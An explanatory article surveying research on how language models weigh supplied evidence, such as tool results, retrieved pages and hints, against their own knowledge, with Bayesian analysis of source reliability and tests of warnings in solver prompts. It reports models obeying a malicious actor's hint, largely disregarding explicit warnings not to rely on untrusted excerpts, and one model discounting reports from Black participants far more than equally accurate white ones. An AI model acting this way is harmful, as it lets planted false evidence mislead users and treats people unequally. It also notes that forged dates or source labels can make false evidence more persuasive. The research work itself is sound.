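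In planner-solver prompting, the same model often serves as both worker and solver. If the worker makes a mistake that is typical of the model, the solver will probably be especially prone to accept it. Kawada and Kellis didn't test such a system, but their results suggest using a different model for one of the two roles.

A wrong number close to the correct answer can help models on hard problems and hurt them on easy ones. On problems that models almost never solved alone, such a number raised the rate of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps by showing roughly where the answer lay. On problems that models solved alone 76.3% of the time, it cut the rate to 22.4%.

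Recognising an error didn't reliably stop a model from repeating it. In one set of tasks, twelve models had to set variables to true or false so that every logical condition in a list was met. The models judged proposed solutions in one trial and received the same proposals as evidence in another. They adopted 93 to 100% of the invalid proposals they had rejected when judging. A solver may therefore be able to detect a fault but not use that ability when it answers.

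### Which sources models prefer

How strongly a claim sways a model also depends on its apparent source. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, all nine models adopted wrong values more often from a tool than from a user. Models also accepted a user's value more often when it was introduced with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", by a median of 17.6 percentage points. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) likewise reports that a false claim swayed models far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when it was presented as the user's own belief.

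Agents are similarly ready to accept what tools return. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) applies the knowledge-conflict test to search engines, code runners and other language models. On average, agents adopted 68.0% of corrupted search results and more than a third of corrupted results from each of the other tools. Attaching information about the source and its reliability reduced these rates only modestly.

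Evidence in a solver prompt often arrives as plain text rather than a tool message, but it may carry just as much weight because solver prompts announce their evidence. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested Claude Opus 5 on invented colour codes, which the model could not have known. Without an announcement, the model adopted a false code from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 in a repeat, but never adopted one that appeared only in an earlier assistant message. When the prompt announced both records in advance, the model adopted the false code in 60 of 60 trials with plain text and 57 of 60 with a tool result. The study tested only one model on one artificial task.

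In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or thing and measured how adding source names changed the answer probabilities. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

When a social media user's table appeared twice, all the models favoured it over the government's, even though the second copy added no information. They still favoured the government's table when a single opposing table named two users who agreed. The repeated text seems to matter more than the number of sources. Telling the models to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their preference for the government's table.

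Planner-solver prompts can produce this kind of repetition automatically. In the run about the 1989 comic book, for example, "Dave Stevens" appears twice, and a solver that responds to repetition would treat the second mention as extra support.

Models also favour some real organisations over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between items with equivalent content but different source names, such as two versions of a news story. Several had strong preferences, and telling them to ignore the source mostly failed to remove these. Some preferences were sensible, such as choosing a medical journal much more often for health papers than for computer vision papers. Others depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its social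 media handle.

These choices were about quality rather than which of two facts was true, but they suggest that whoever controls a page could easily make false evidence on it more persuasive by writing the page's source label.

### The case for following the text and the case for resisting it

One argument for having models follow supplied text is that their own knowledge is often missing or out of date. A company that gives a model its current prices wouldn't want it to answer with last year's from memory. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one. On news questions, the figures were 8.8% and 97.1%.

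Training a model to rely on the supplied text can also improve its reading comprehension. Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, and the model learned to rely on the passage. Its exact-match score rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on unaltered questions whose answers were new to it.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, take this aim further by trying to prevent the model from learning any facts about named things. Before training, software replaces the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as PERSON184. When the model is used, the software does the same to every question and passage, then restores the names in the answer. These models learn almost no such facts, but they do better at reading comprehension than ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. With search results, a 1.7-billion-parameter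 version scored 44.9% on Natural Questions, compared with 35.7% for its ordinary counterpart. It abstained on 19% of questions, while the ordinary model abstained on 11%.

These were small models with little training, and the gains came mainly in cases where the evidence was incomplete or noisy. Misleading evidence is harder for this design to handle. If the passage about Tami Lynn's song names Anne Archer instead, the model receives a placeholder for a person either way, so it cannot detect the wrong name.

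Others want models to keep enough knowledge to reject such a passage. In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks, taken from a forum joke and a satirical article. A model that always follows its sources would repeat both. Quoting a source accurately also doesn't help someone who needs a safe drug dose if the source is wrong.

### Why no fixed rule serves both aims

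Suppose someone asks a model who the mayor of a town is. The model learned in training that it is Adams, but a search result dated last month lists Baker. Baker may have won an election after the model was trained, or Baker may be the previous mayor and someone put a new date on an old page.

| Rule | Baker has taken office | The date is forged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the page | Right | Wrong |
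| Keep the model's answer | Wrong | Right |
| Abstain | No answer | No answer |

The prompt and the model's knowledge are the same in both cases, so any rule based only on these must treat both cases alike. The signs that helped in ClashEval don't help here, because the model's confidence in Adams is the same each time and Baker is a plausible mayor.

The best rule therefore depends on how often pages like this one are right. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and the page is right in a fraction f of such conflicts. Always following the page scores 2f − 1 on average, and always keeping the model's answer scores 1 − 2f. At f = 0.9, following the page scores 0.8. At f = 0.3, it scores −0.4, while keeping the model's answer scores 0.4.

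Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show that this holds for any rule that takes no account of f. If such a rule scores S(1) when every page is right and S(0) when every page is wrong, its score on a mixture is:

S(f) = f × S(1) + (1 − f) × S(0)

This relationship is linear, so a rule that does well on right pages and badly on wrong ones does steadily worse as the share of wrong pages grows. If f is known, a system can switch to the best rule for that mixture.

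The GRACE benchmark keeps the question the same and changes only the facts supplied from a database. Thirteen existing methods were tested on it and scored by correct answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions. With one Qwen model, methods that followed the supplied facts, or let the model decide whether to, scored 64 to 72 when the facts were correct and −57 to −74 when the answer in them was replaced with a wrong one. Two methods that started from the model's own knowledge avoided most of that loss, but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were correct.

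AdaCAD, a more adaptive method, gives the text more influence the further it moves the model from its original prediction. But this disagreement doesn't show whether the text or the model is wrong. When the supplied facts were wrong, AdaCAD gave them nearly the same average weight whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer alone, it gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% without it.

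Pham Van and Tran's own system estimates how reliable the model's knowledge is and takes f as a setting. With f set to its true value, the system beat the best existing method by up to 26 points, but it brought no improvement where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. A developer would also have to estimate f, which may change with the search engine or the subject.

If most sources are good, though, a simple rule may lose little accuracy. For a source that is right 80% of the time and otherwise close to the truth, Kawada and Kellis estimate that always consulting it lowers accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with an ideal policy, while never consulting it lowers accuracy by 18 to 35 points. Even so, a system that correctly assumes 90% of such pages are right will follow the page about the mayor and be wrong whenever the date is forged. To tell a real date from a forged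 one, it would need something like the town's official website, which a solver can't look up.

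## How far a model should discount a source it is told not to trust

In the example of the town's mayor, the best rule depended on how often pages like that one are right, which the solver couldn't know. A prompt can include the source's reliability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, then gives exactly how much an answer's log-odds should change, and researchers can measure how close models come to that amount.

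### The discount under Bayes' rule

Suppose a question has four options and a source names the right one with probability r. When the source errs, it is equally likely to name any of the three wrong options. It names option B. If B is right, the chance of this was r. If B is wrong, the chance was (1 − r)/3, because B is one of three wrong options it could have named. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of B by the ratio of these two chances, so the log-odds of B change by:

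log(3r/(1 − r))

The table shows the effect on an option that the model gave a 30% chance before it heard from the source.

| Source's accuracy (r) | Odds multiplied by | Change in log-odds | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 27 | +3.30 | 92% |
| 50% | 3 | +1.10 | 56% |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 5% | 0.16 | −1.85 | 6% |
| 0% | 0 | −∞ | 0% |

On a four-option question, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than random guessing, so its choice carries no information. A source that is right only 5% of the time does worse than guessing, so if it picks B, that is evidence against B.

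Most questions that reach a solver have no list of options, so they need a more general formula, which Kawada and Kellis give. The proposed answer's log-odds against a rival should change by log(r/(1 − r)) − log ν, where ν is the chance that the source would give this particular answer if the rival were true and the source erred. With three equally likely errors, ν is 1/3 and the formula is the same as before. If the errors are spread evenly over a thousand wrong answers, even a source that is right only 5% of the time adds 3.96 to the log-odds, because a mistake would hardly ever produce that exact answer.

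But real errors tend to cluster. Suppose the worker in the run about the 1989 comic book is right half the time and otherwise always returns "Dave Stevens". Then ν is 1 and the formula gives zero, so the name should not change the odds between Stevens and O'Barr.

### What a warning without a number conveys

A warning such as "trust them with caution" does not specify r. A reader can infer that r is probably lower than it seemed, but not how much lower. For a single report, only the average of the possible values matters. A reader who thinks a source equally likely to be 90% or 20% accurate can treat it as 55% accurate, which gives a shift of +1.30 on a four-option question. The warning would justify ignoring the source only if it lowered that average to 25%, and moving away from the source's answer only if it lowered the average further.

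The warnings in solver prompts don't go nearly that far. Lagent's prompt says that some of the information contains noise. If one of five results is false and the solver can't tell which, each is 80% likely to be right, which still justifies a shift of +2.48. The published ReWOO wording warns only of irrelevant passages, so it implies an even smaller discount.

Other warnings are instructions not to rely on a source's answer. A model that follows one should have a shift of zero, whatever r is.

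A malicious source is harder to assess. If it always names a wrong option, r is 0 and the reader can rule that option out. But a source that expects distrust could name the right option so that the reader rejects it. A zero or negative shift is reasonable here. A positive shift makes sense only if the reader thinks the source names the right option more often than a guesser would.

### Answers from a professor, a friend and a dog

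*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measured these shifts in three small models that reason before they answer: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, the researchers took 800 four-option exam questions from MMLU and picked one option on each as the target, whether or not it was right. They then added a hint that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog thought the target was the answer, and asked what the model thought.

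A single reply doesn't reveal a probability, so they ran each prompt 500 times (200 for SmolLM3) and counted how often the model ended on the target. The table gives the average shift in the target's log-odds for two of the models, along with the accuracy r at which Bayes' rule would justify each shift. The value of r comes from setting log(3r/(1 − r)) equal to the shift.

| Source of the hint | Qwen: shift | Accuracy that would justify it | Gemma: shift | Accuracy that would justify it |
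| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professor | 3.86 | 94% | 3.42 | 91% |
| Dog | 2.40 | 79% | 2.08 | 73% |

On average, Qwen weighted the dog's opinion as if the dog were right 79% of the time. The results for the friend were almost identical.

The average shift was nearly the same for targets that started between 10% and 90%. A shift of 2.40 multiplies the odds by 11, which moves a 10% option to 55%, a 50% option to 92% and a 90% option to 99%. The hint also left the ratios between the other three options' probabilities roughly unchanged.

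This is the pattern that Bayes' rule produces for a source of fixed accuracy. It also means the models kept their earlier view at almost full weight. The estimates ranged from 0.92 to 1.09, on a scale where a rational reasoner scores 1. Those are well above the weights that Kawada and Kellis measured in arithmetic, which were at most 0.65. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Guo and colleagues counted final answers after free reasoning, so the discrepancy doesn't show that either study is mistaken.

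How far a source moved Qwen varied a lot from question to question, and much of that variation was shared across sources. On questions where the dog moved Qwen a long way, the friend usually did too (the correlation was 0.86). Predicting one source's effect on a question from the effects of the other two gave between a quarter and a little over a third of the error from using that source's average alone.

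### Stated accuracy barely changes the shift

The models' shifts have the right form. To test whether they also have the right size, the researchers replaced the professor with an independent predictor, stated its accuracy, and added that its errors fell evenly on the three wrong options. This predictor matches the source in the derivation above. They tested Qwen and Gemma on 200 questions each.

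| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

As the source's stated reliability rises from 5% to 95%, the shift should grow by 5.89. It grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, or 25% and 7% of the required amount. Both models responded to an option being named, and the stated reliability made little difference. Excessive trust alone doesn't explain this, because at 95% Qwen's shift was almost exactly right and Gemma's was too small.

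The 0% row is the most striking because readers can interpret it without probability theory. If a predictor is never right, the option it picks must be wrong, yet Qwen chose that option in 79% of its replies, up from 49% with no hint.

The models could move away from an option when the prompt stated the evidence against it in words. When told that a professor thought the answer was *not* the target, Qwen shifted by −3.1 on average and Gemma by −1.5. Their difficulty seems to be in treating a low percentage as evidence against the answer.

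The shifts in the 0% row are consistent with Bayes' rule only if Qwen assigns 71% accuracy to a predictor described as never right, and Gemma assigns it 65%. A model might assign such a predictor some accuracy despite the description, especially when the predictor agrees with the model's own answer, but 71% and 65% are extremely high for a source described as always wrong.

### Malicious sources and explicit warnings

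Guo and colleagues also attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model. The average shift fell to +0.44 in both models, enough to raise an option from 50% to 61%. This is far smaller than the dog's effect, but it still favors the suggested option, when a hint meant to mislead should make that option less likely. The shift varied widely between questions and was negative for many of them. In some replies, the models rejected the option because of the actor's stated intent. In others, they treated the suggestion as an instruction, as when Gemma reasoned that it had to select the letter the malicious actor believed was correct.

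The next test is closer to a solver's prompt. The researchers put the professor's or dog's opinion in an excerpt that the prompt attributed to an external question-and-answer page. In one version, they warned just before the excerpt that it was untrusted and added, "Do not rely on its suggested answer or follow its instructions." The suggested answer was wrong on all 200 of Gemma's questions and 188 of Qwen's 200. The last column shows how the average shifts would change an option that started at 30%.

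| Model and source | Hint alone | Inside an excerpt | Excerpt with warning | A 30% option, without → with warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, professor | 3.03 | 3.60 | 2.06 | 94% → 77% |
| Gemma, dog | 1.91 | 3.18 | 1.63 | 91% → 69% |
| Qwen, professor | 3.68 | 3.67 | 1.71 | 94% → 70% |
| Qwen, dog | 2.23 | 2.01 | 0.99 | 76% → 54% |

The warning is far blunter than anything in the published solver prompts, yet it removed only 43 to 53% of the shift, when following it would have removed all of it. In Gemma, presenting the dog's opinion as a retrieved excerpt raised the shift from 1.91 to 3.18, so most of the warning's effect there was to cancel the authority that the excerpt had added.

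We can't tell from these averages whether the model trusts the source a bit less in every run, or ignores the warning in some runs and obeys it completely in others. For Qwen and the professor, the second pattern would also put an option at 70% if the model ignored the warning in about 63% of runs. The two patterns are quite different for a developer.

### Training that rewards following hints

Guo and colleagues suggest that these habits come from the later stages of training, in which developers reward a model for some answers and penalise it for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose the reward for choosing a hinted answer is R and the weight of the penalty is β. Compared with the earlier model given the same hint, the best policy adds R/β to the log-odds of the hinted answer, and this amount is the same for every question and every source.

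That isn't quite the shift they measured, which compares one trained model with and without a hint. They connect the two with an identity:

shift = A + B − C

A is the earlier model's response to the hint. B is the change training makes to the answer when the hint is present, and C is the side effect of training on the answer when there is no hint.

They then trained a very small model on 800 invented questions with four answers each. One source named the right answer 25% of the time, no better than chance, and another 47.5% of the time. In the first stage, the model learned the correct shifts, about 0 for the useless source and 1 for the other. In the second, it received the same reward for following either source, with R = 1 and β = 0.6. If training had reached the best policy and had no side effects, this would have added 1.67 to both shifts, giving the useless source the weight of one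 that is right 64% of the time. In the actual run, the useless source's shift did become substantially positive, and the average shift was again roughly constant across starting probabilities.

The experiment shows that such a reward is enough to make a model follow a worthless source, but not that this happened to Qwen or Gemma, whose training records the researchers didn't have. The similarity between the toy model's curves and the real ones is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose when to stop training partly to get that match.

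The mechanism also doesn't explain the main failure, which is the small difference between the shifts at 5% and 95% accuracy. It would account for a positive shift at 25%, but an equal reward raises the response to every source by the same amount, so the better source should still get the larger response, as it did in the toy model. Perhaps the models never learned to convert a stated percentage into evidence.

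### Tests on larger models

Guo and colleagues tested only models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters because running every prompt hundreds of times takes a lot of compute. The closest test on larger models is in Ravikiran and Vohra's *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026). They told four models that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model that had answered correctly without the hint switched to that option.

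| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Claude and the large Gemma model followed the source much more often when the prompt called it 90% accurate, so some larger models use the stated accuracy. Qwen3-32B ignored it and followed all three sources at about the same rate. The stated accuracy also had little effect on GPT-5.4, which rarely followed any of them.

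GPT-5.4's result looks best because the named option was always wrong, which the model couldn't know. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, and from versions of it in Indian languages. With ten options and evenly spread errors, a 90% accurate source multiplies the odds of its choice by 81. A model that believed the claim should therefore keep its own answer only if it had thought that answer more than 81 times as likely as the named one. GPT-5.4 answered 46% of the questions correctly without a hint, so it probably wasn't often that sure. More likely, it mostly disbelieved the claim about the source.

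The models in this test had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The researchers also didn't measure how often a model would switch to the same option after a meaningless extra sentence, so the smallest switching rates may be noise.

Other studies find weak discounting in larger models too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gave models a scene and a conclusion about it, then one more fact. For example, the scene might be wet ground and umbrellas, the conclusion that it has rained, and the added fact that a water festival is taking place nearby. The models moved their probabilities in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of 15 setups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the shift was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller when the fact was introduced with "Someone said that" instead of presented as something learned. Nobody knows the correct discount for an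 anonymous remark, so the study can't show that these discounts are too small.

Even when models can judge a source, they may not act on the judgment. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, numerical questions, then told them what a named news outlet had given as the answer. The correlation between the outlet's reliability and the size of the model's revision was between 0.02 and 0.06, and larger or newer models did no better. The researchers then had the models rate each outlet before revising. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with published ones, so the models could partly distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones. But the correlation between the models' revisions and their own ratings was only 0.46. Rating the outlets first raised the correlation between revisions and published reliability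 only to 0.09.

A source's reliability should also affect how quickly a model drops its claim once other evidence contradicts it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a source's estimate of the probability that a coin would land heads, told them the source had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time, and then showed them new tosses. Of six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the weaker source from the start and dropped that source's claim when the tosses contradicted it. The same model ignored stated accuracy in Ravikiran and Vohra's test, so the skill evidently depends on the task.

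Written reasoning helped with a related problem in the coin study. When the nine models answered directly, they gave 64 earlier tosses the weight of anywhere from 9 to 151 new ones. When three of the larger models reasoned first, they wrote down the counts and gave the earlier tosses the weight of 58 to 67 new ones. Guo's small models also reasoned before answering and still went wrong, so the benefit may depend on whether a model does the calculation.

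### A vague warning on a newer model

The tests with stated accuracy don't show how a more capable model responds to a warning without a number. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a small scale. The models had to work out which of two urns someone was drawing from, one with mostly red chips and one with mostly blue. Another participant also drew a chip and reported its colour, truthfully 80% of the time, but the prompt didn't give the models that figure, so they had to estimate the participant's reliability. With only two colours, an estimate of 0.5 means treating the report as uninformative.

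The researchers then told GPT-5.6 Luna, at a low reasoning setting, that the participant's reports "are not always accurate". The warning is true of a source that is right 80% of the time, and the model's estimates were already close to 80%. When the model gave the participant any credit, its average estimate fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.77. But it far more often set the estimate to exactly 0.5, which discards the report. The share of reports it discarded rose from 13% to 37% for participants whom the prompt described as white, and from 34% to 72% for participants described as Black, whose reports were just as accurate.

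This model therefore responded to a vague warning in an all-or-nothing way, and it treated sources that deserved equal trust differently. It also discounted too much, whereas Guo's models kept too much of the shift after a warning. A developer can't assume that the same warning will make every model err in the same direction.

### From a hint to a solver's evidence

A hint gives only an answer, while a solver usually gets text with details and reasons. The solver can check these against the question or other results, which might make a false claim easier to reject. But reasons can also persuade, as the false health documents did. The results for hints therefore don't show how well a warning works on documents that include details and reasons.

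Sound evidence greatly improves accuracy when a prompt also contains a false hint. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models including Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss on prompts with a confident hint at an answer. It reports that complete evidence raised accuracy by 83.4 percentage points over neutral evidence, and still by 75.1 points when the user insisted on the hint. A solver with one careless worker and several good ones may also have sound evidence alongside the false claim. The solver in the comic-book run lacked such evidence because the later steps had inherited the error.

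A developer could replace the vague warning with an estimate of each worker's accuracy. Arnold and colleagues found that models can learn a source's accuracy from experience. When they scored GPT-5.6 Luna's estimates and revealed after each round whether the report had been true, its average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76 over twelve rounds, close to the true 0.8. A solver answers once and gets no such feedback, so the developer would have to collect each worker's track record and put it in the prompt. Even then, the solver might not use it. In an example from *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), four systems identified which of two conflicting sources had the better record, but some didn't change their answer when the researchers swapped the records.

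## Whether a general warning improves answers

A warning that makes a model doubt false evidence may also make it doubt sound evidence. Several of the best-known tests of warnings cannot detect this effect because they use only false evidence.

### What a fair test compares

A fair test gives a model the same questions with and without the warning, using both sound and bad evidence. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a good way to prepare the evidence, in which annotators write four versions of each task: one with no added context, one with context that implies a plausible wrong answer, one with context that points to the right answer in the same style and with about the same confidence, and one with irrelevant text of similar length. Matching the style keeps a model from rejecting false passages just because they are written less well.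 Running all four versions with and without a warning gives eight conditions.

A test of a warning has to include sound evidence, because the warning can also spoil correct answers. Suppose a solver answers 100 questions, getting 80 right from sound evidence and 20 wrong because of false evidence. If a warning corrects 10 of the wrong answers and spoils 5 of the right ones, the number of correct answers rises from 80 to 85. A test on only the 20 questions with false evidence would miss the 5 spoiled answers and show errors falling by half.

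Now suppose false evidence misleads the solver on only 5 questions. The warning corrects 2 of those answers. If it makes correct answers wrong at the same rate as before, it changes about 6 of the other 95 to wrong answers, and the number of correct answers falls from 95 to 91.

In general, let m be the share of answers that are misled, g the share of those that the warning rescues, and h the share of sound answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is:

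m × g − (1 − m) × h

This is positive when m is greater than h/(g + h). With g = 1/2 and h = 1/16, as in the example, the warning helps only if more than one answer in nine is misled. The threshold is lower if a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, a warning that turns the answers it spoils into abstentions raises the average score when more than one answer in 17 is misled.

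A solver can be misled on far fewer questions than come with false evidence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 chose a false option 21% of the time when the prompt contained fabricated evidence for it, and 49% of the time when the prompt simply gave it as the answer. For the weaker R1-14B, the rates were 63% and 73%. If a fifth of a solver's questions came with false evidence, then at these rates it would mislead GPT-5.4 on 4 to 10% of all questions and R1-14B on 13 to 15%. The warning in the example would then lower GPT-5.4's accuracy and raise R1-14B's. A warning helps a model less if the model already resists false evidence, unless the warning also spoils fewer of that model's correct answers.

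A test also needs many questions. In the first example, the warning improved 10 answers and made 5 worse. If improvements and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. With 400 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 40 to 20, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

### Instructions to ignore irrelevant text

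The published ReWOO sentence advises caution because of irrelevant information. Shi, Chen and colleagues tested a similar instruction the same year in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). They made many versions of 100 school maths problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added, and tested models on a sample of 4,000 versions. For example, they added a sentence about Claire's father to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire.

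Some prompts began with "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." With one worked example in the prompt, this instruction raised the accuracy of Codex, an early OpenAI model, from 72.4% to 77.8%. Codex had solved 95% of the original problems, which had no irrelevant information, so the instruction recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy. A neutral instruction to solve school maths problems made no significant difference, which suggests that the improvement came from the permission to ignore information.

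Shi and colleagues also tested whether the instruction lowers accuracy on ordinary problems, using two existing test sets and three ways of prompting. The instruction changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +1.3 percentage points, with an average close to zero. That makes sense, because telling a model it may skip irrelevant text does harm only if the model skips something it needs.

Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *R3 Prompting* that the same instruction had limited effect. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind most of the ReWOO experiments, on five sets of maths problems with distracting text. The paper reports an average of 79.7% without the instruction and 81.8% with it. However, the five scores without the instruction actually average 80.7%, so the gain was about 1.1 points.

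The disagreement may come from the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Study | Model | Worked examples | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues | Codex | 0 | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Shi and colleagues | Codex | 1 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| Shi and colleagues | Codex, two-step problems | 4 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Shi and colleagues | Codex, longer problems | 4 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
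| Shi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 1 | 68.4 | 71.3 |
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | 80.7 | 81.8 |

With four examples, Shi and colleagues' gain shrank to 1.2 points, about the same as Tian and colleagues found with eight. A ReWOO solver gets no worked examples, and the gain without any was only 1.5 points. But Codex solved fewer than a third of the problems in that setting, so the result is weak evidence about a capable solver.

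Shi and colleagues also tried the instruction on questions about long football reports, which naturally contain irrelevant details. These reports are more like a solver's evidence than a maths problem with one irrelevant sentence added. The instruction raised scores by 1.0 to 2.6 points.

Asking the model to select the relevant text worked better than telling it that it could ignore irrelevant text. In Tian and colleagues' method, one call copies out the key sentences, another turns them into variables, and a third solves the problem. This method averaged 85.8%, four percentage points more than the instruction did, but it takes three calls per question.

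### General warnings about false documents

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) reports an early test of a warning that, unlike the instruction to ignore irrelevant text, asks a model to reject some text that answers the question. The researchers added fabricated passages to a Wikipedia collection, then used a search to give GPT-3.5 ten passages for each of 1,500 questions. The warning said that "a minor portion of the passages may be designed to mislead you".

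| Fabricated passages | Exact match without the warning | With the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written to support a chosen false answer | 30.1% | 32.5% |
| Real passages with altered facts | 27.3% | 25.5% |
| The false answer reworded ten ways | 23.7% | 23.7% |

GPT-3.5 scored 37.1% with the original collection and no warning. The warning recovered about a third of the points lost to one kind of fabrication, slightly lowered the score for another and didn't change it for the third. Altered passages keep much of their original wording, so a model looking for suspicious text may find little. The researchers didn't test the warning on the original collection, so its effect there is unknown.

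A newer model responded much more strongly to a different wording. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, gave six models multiple-choice questions with a false document. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to tell each model to "choose the option based on your own knowledge" if the document seemed incorrect. On questions from Natural Questions, GPT-4o followed the false document 69% less often than without the warning, and GPT-4o mini 20% less often. The other four, open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, barely changed.

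These conditions favoured the warning. Han and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the document, so it could always rely on its own knowledge. They also tested no sound documents, so a model that ignored every document would have had a perfect score. In ClashEval, GPT-4o often needed the document to answer correctly, so the same warning could cause many more wrong answers if it led the model to reject sound documents.

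Even an instruction to trust the text can make answers less accurate. In a further test on MisleadQA, Wang and colleagues told six models to answer from the passage and to abstain if it didn't settle the question. With a sound passage, the share of correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. Abstentions rose by only 0.6 points, so most of the lost answers became wrong ones. The instruction changed several things at once, and the researchers couldn't say which part caused the drop. The result is still a good reason to measure how any added instruction affects accuracy when the evidence is sound.

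### A paired test on newer models

*GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) is one of the few large studies to test recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with and without a warning. The models had to say where a photograph was taken, given a hint such as "I took this photo near Bastille". Each hint was true but imprecise, naming a place 0.5 to 6 kilometres from the correct location. In half of the runs, the prompt included a warning that the location might be inaccurate and an instruction to rely mainly on the image.

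The researchers compared 8,215 pairs of answers to prompts that differed only in the warning. An answer counted as correct if it was within a kilometre of the true location and more specific than the city. The researchers also separated places the models could usually recognise without a hint from places they usually couldn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the warning.

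| Distance from the hint to the true location | Recognisable places | Other places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5–1.5 km | 67.9 → 69.4 | 36.1 → 35.4 |
| 1.5–3 km | 51.4 → 55.5 | 17.7 → 18.1 |
| 3–6 km | 48.2 → 54.2 | 15.8 → 17.3 |
| All distances | 55.2 → 59.2 | 22.6 → 23.0 |

Nearby hints are better evidence than distant ones, so the rows show roughly how the warning's effect varies with the quality of the evidence. For recognisable places, the gain from the warning grew from 1.5 points with the nearest hints to 6.0 with the farthest. For other places, the overall change was too small to distinguish from chance.

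The warning reduced how often the models repeated the hinted place, from 18.7% to 12.6% for recognisable places and from 29.4% to 21.0% for the others. It improved the answers only when the photograph gave the models better evidence than the hint. On recognisable places, Claude Opus 5 gained 6.2 points, Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 3.1, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate model, gained 0.4.

The same limit probably applies to solvers. Distrusting the evidence can help a solver with Rebecca's hours, because it can recalculate them from the question, but it won't help much with the 1989 comic book. But false evidence could affect models differently from the imprecise hints in this test. The warning also told the models what to use instead, which the published solver prompts don't do.

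The warning also made answers less specific, which the accuracy figures don't reflect. The share of answers specific enough to identify a building fell from 27.9% to 24.7%, because the models more often named only a neighbourhood. A solver might likewise respond to a warning with a vaguer answer, which would be safer but less useful.

Zhang and Wang also had three of the models complete a checklist of visual clues before answering. The models filled in the checklist properly, but it made no significant difference for either group of places. Going through the evidence more carefully didn't reveal clues they had missed.

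### Sceptical prompts and impossible treatments

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on clinical trial documents. The researchers started with 203 questions about whether a treatment led to a higher, lower or similar outcome compared with an alternative, each with the trials needed to answer it. They then replaced the treatment throughout the question and trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. One altered trial reports that offering patients a ladder increased their use of HIV medication.

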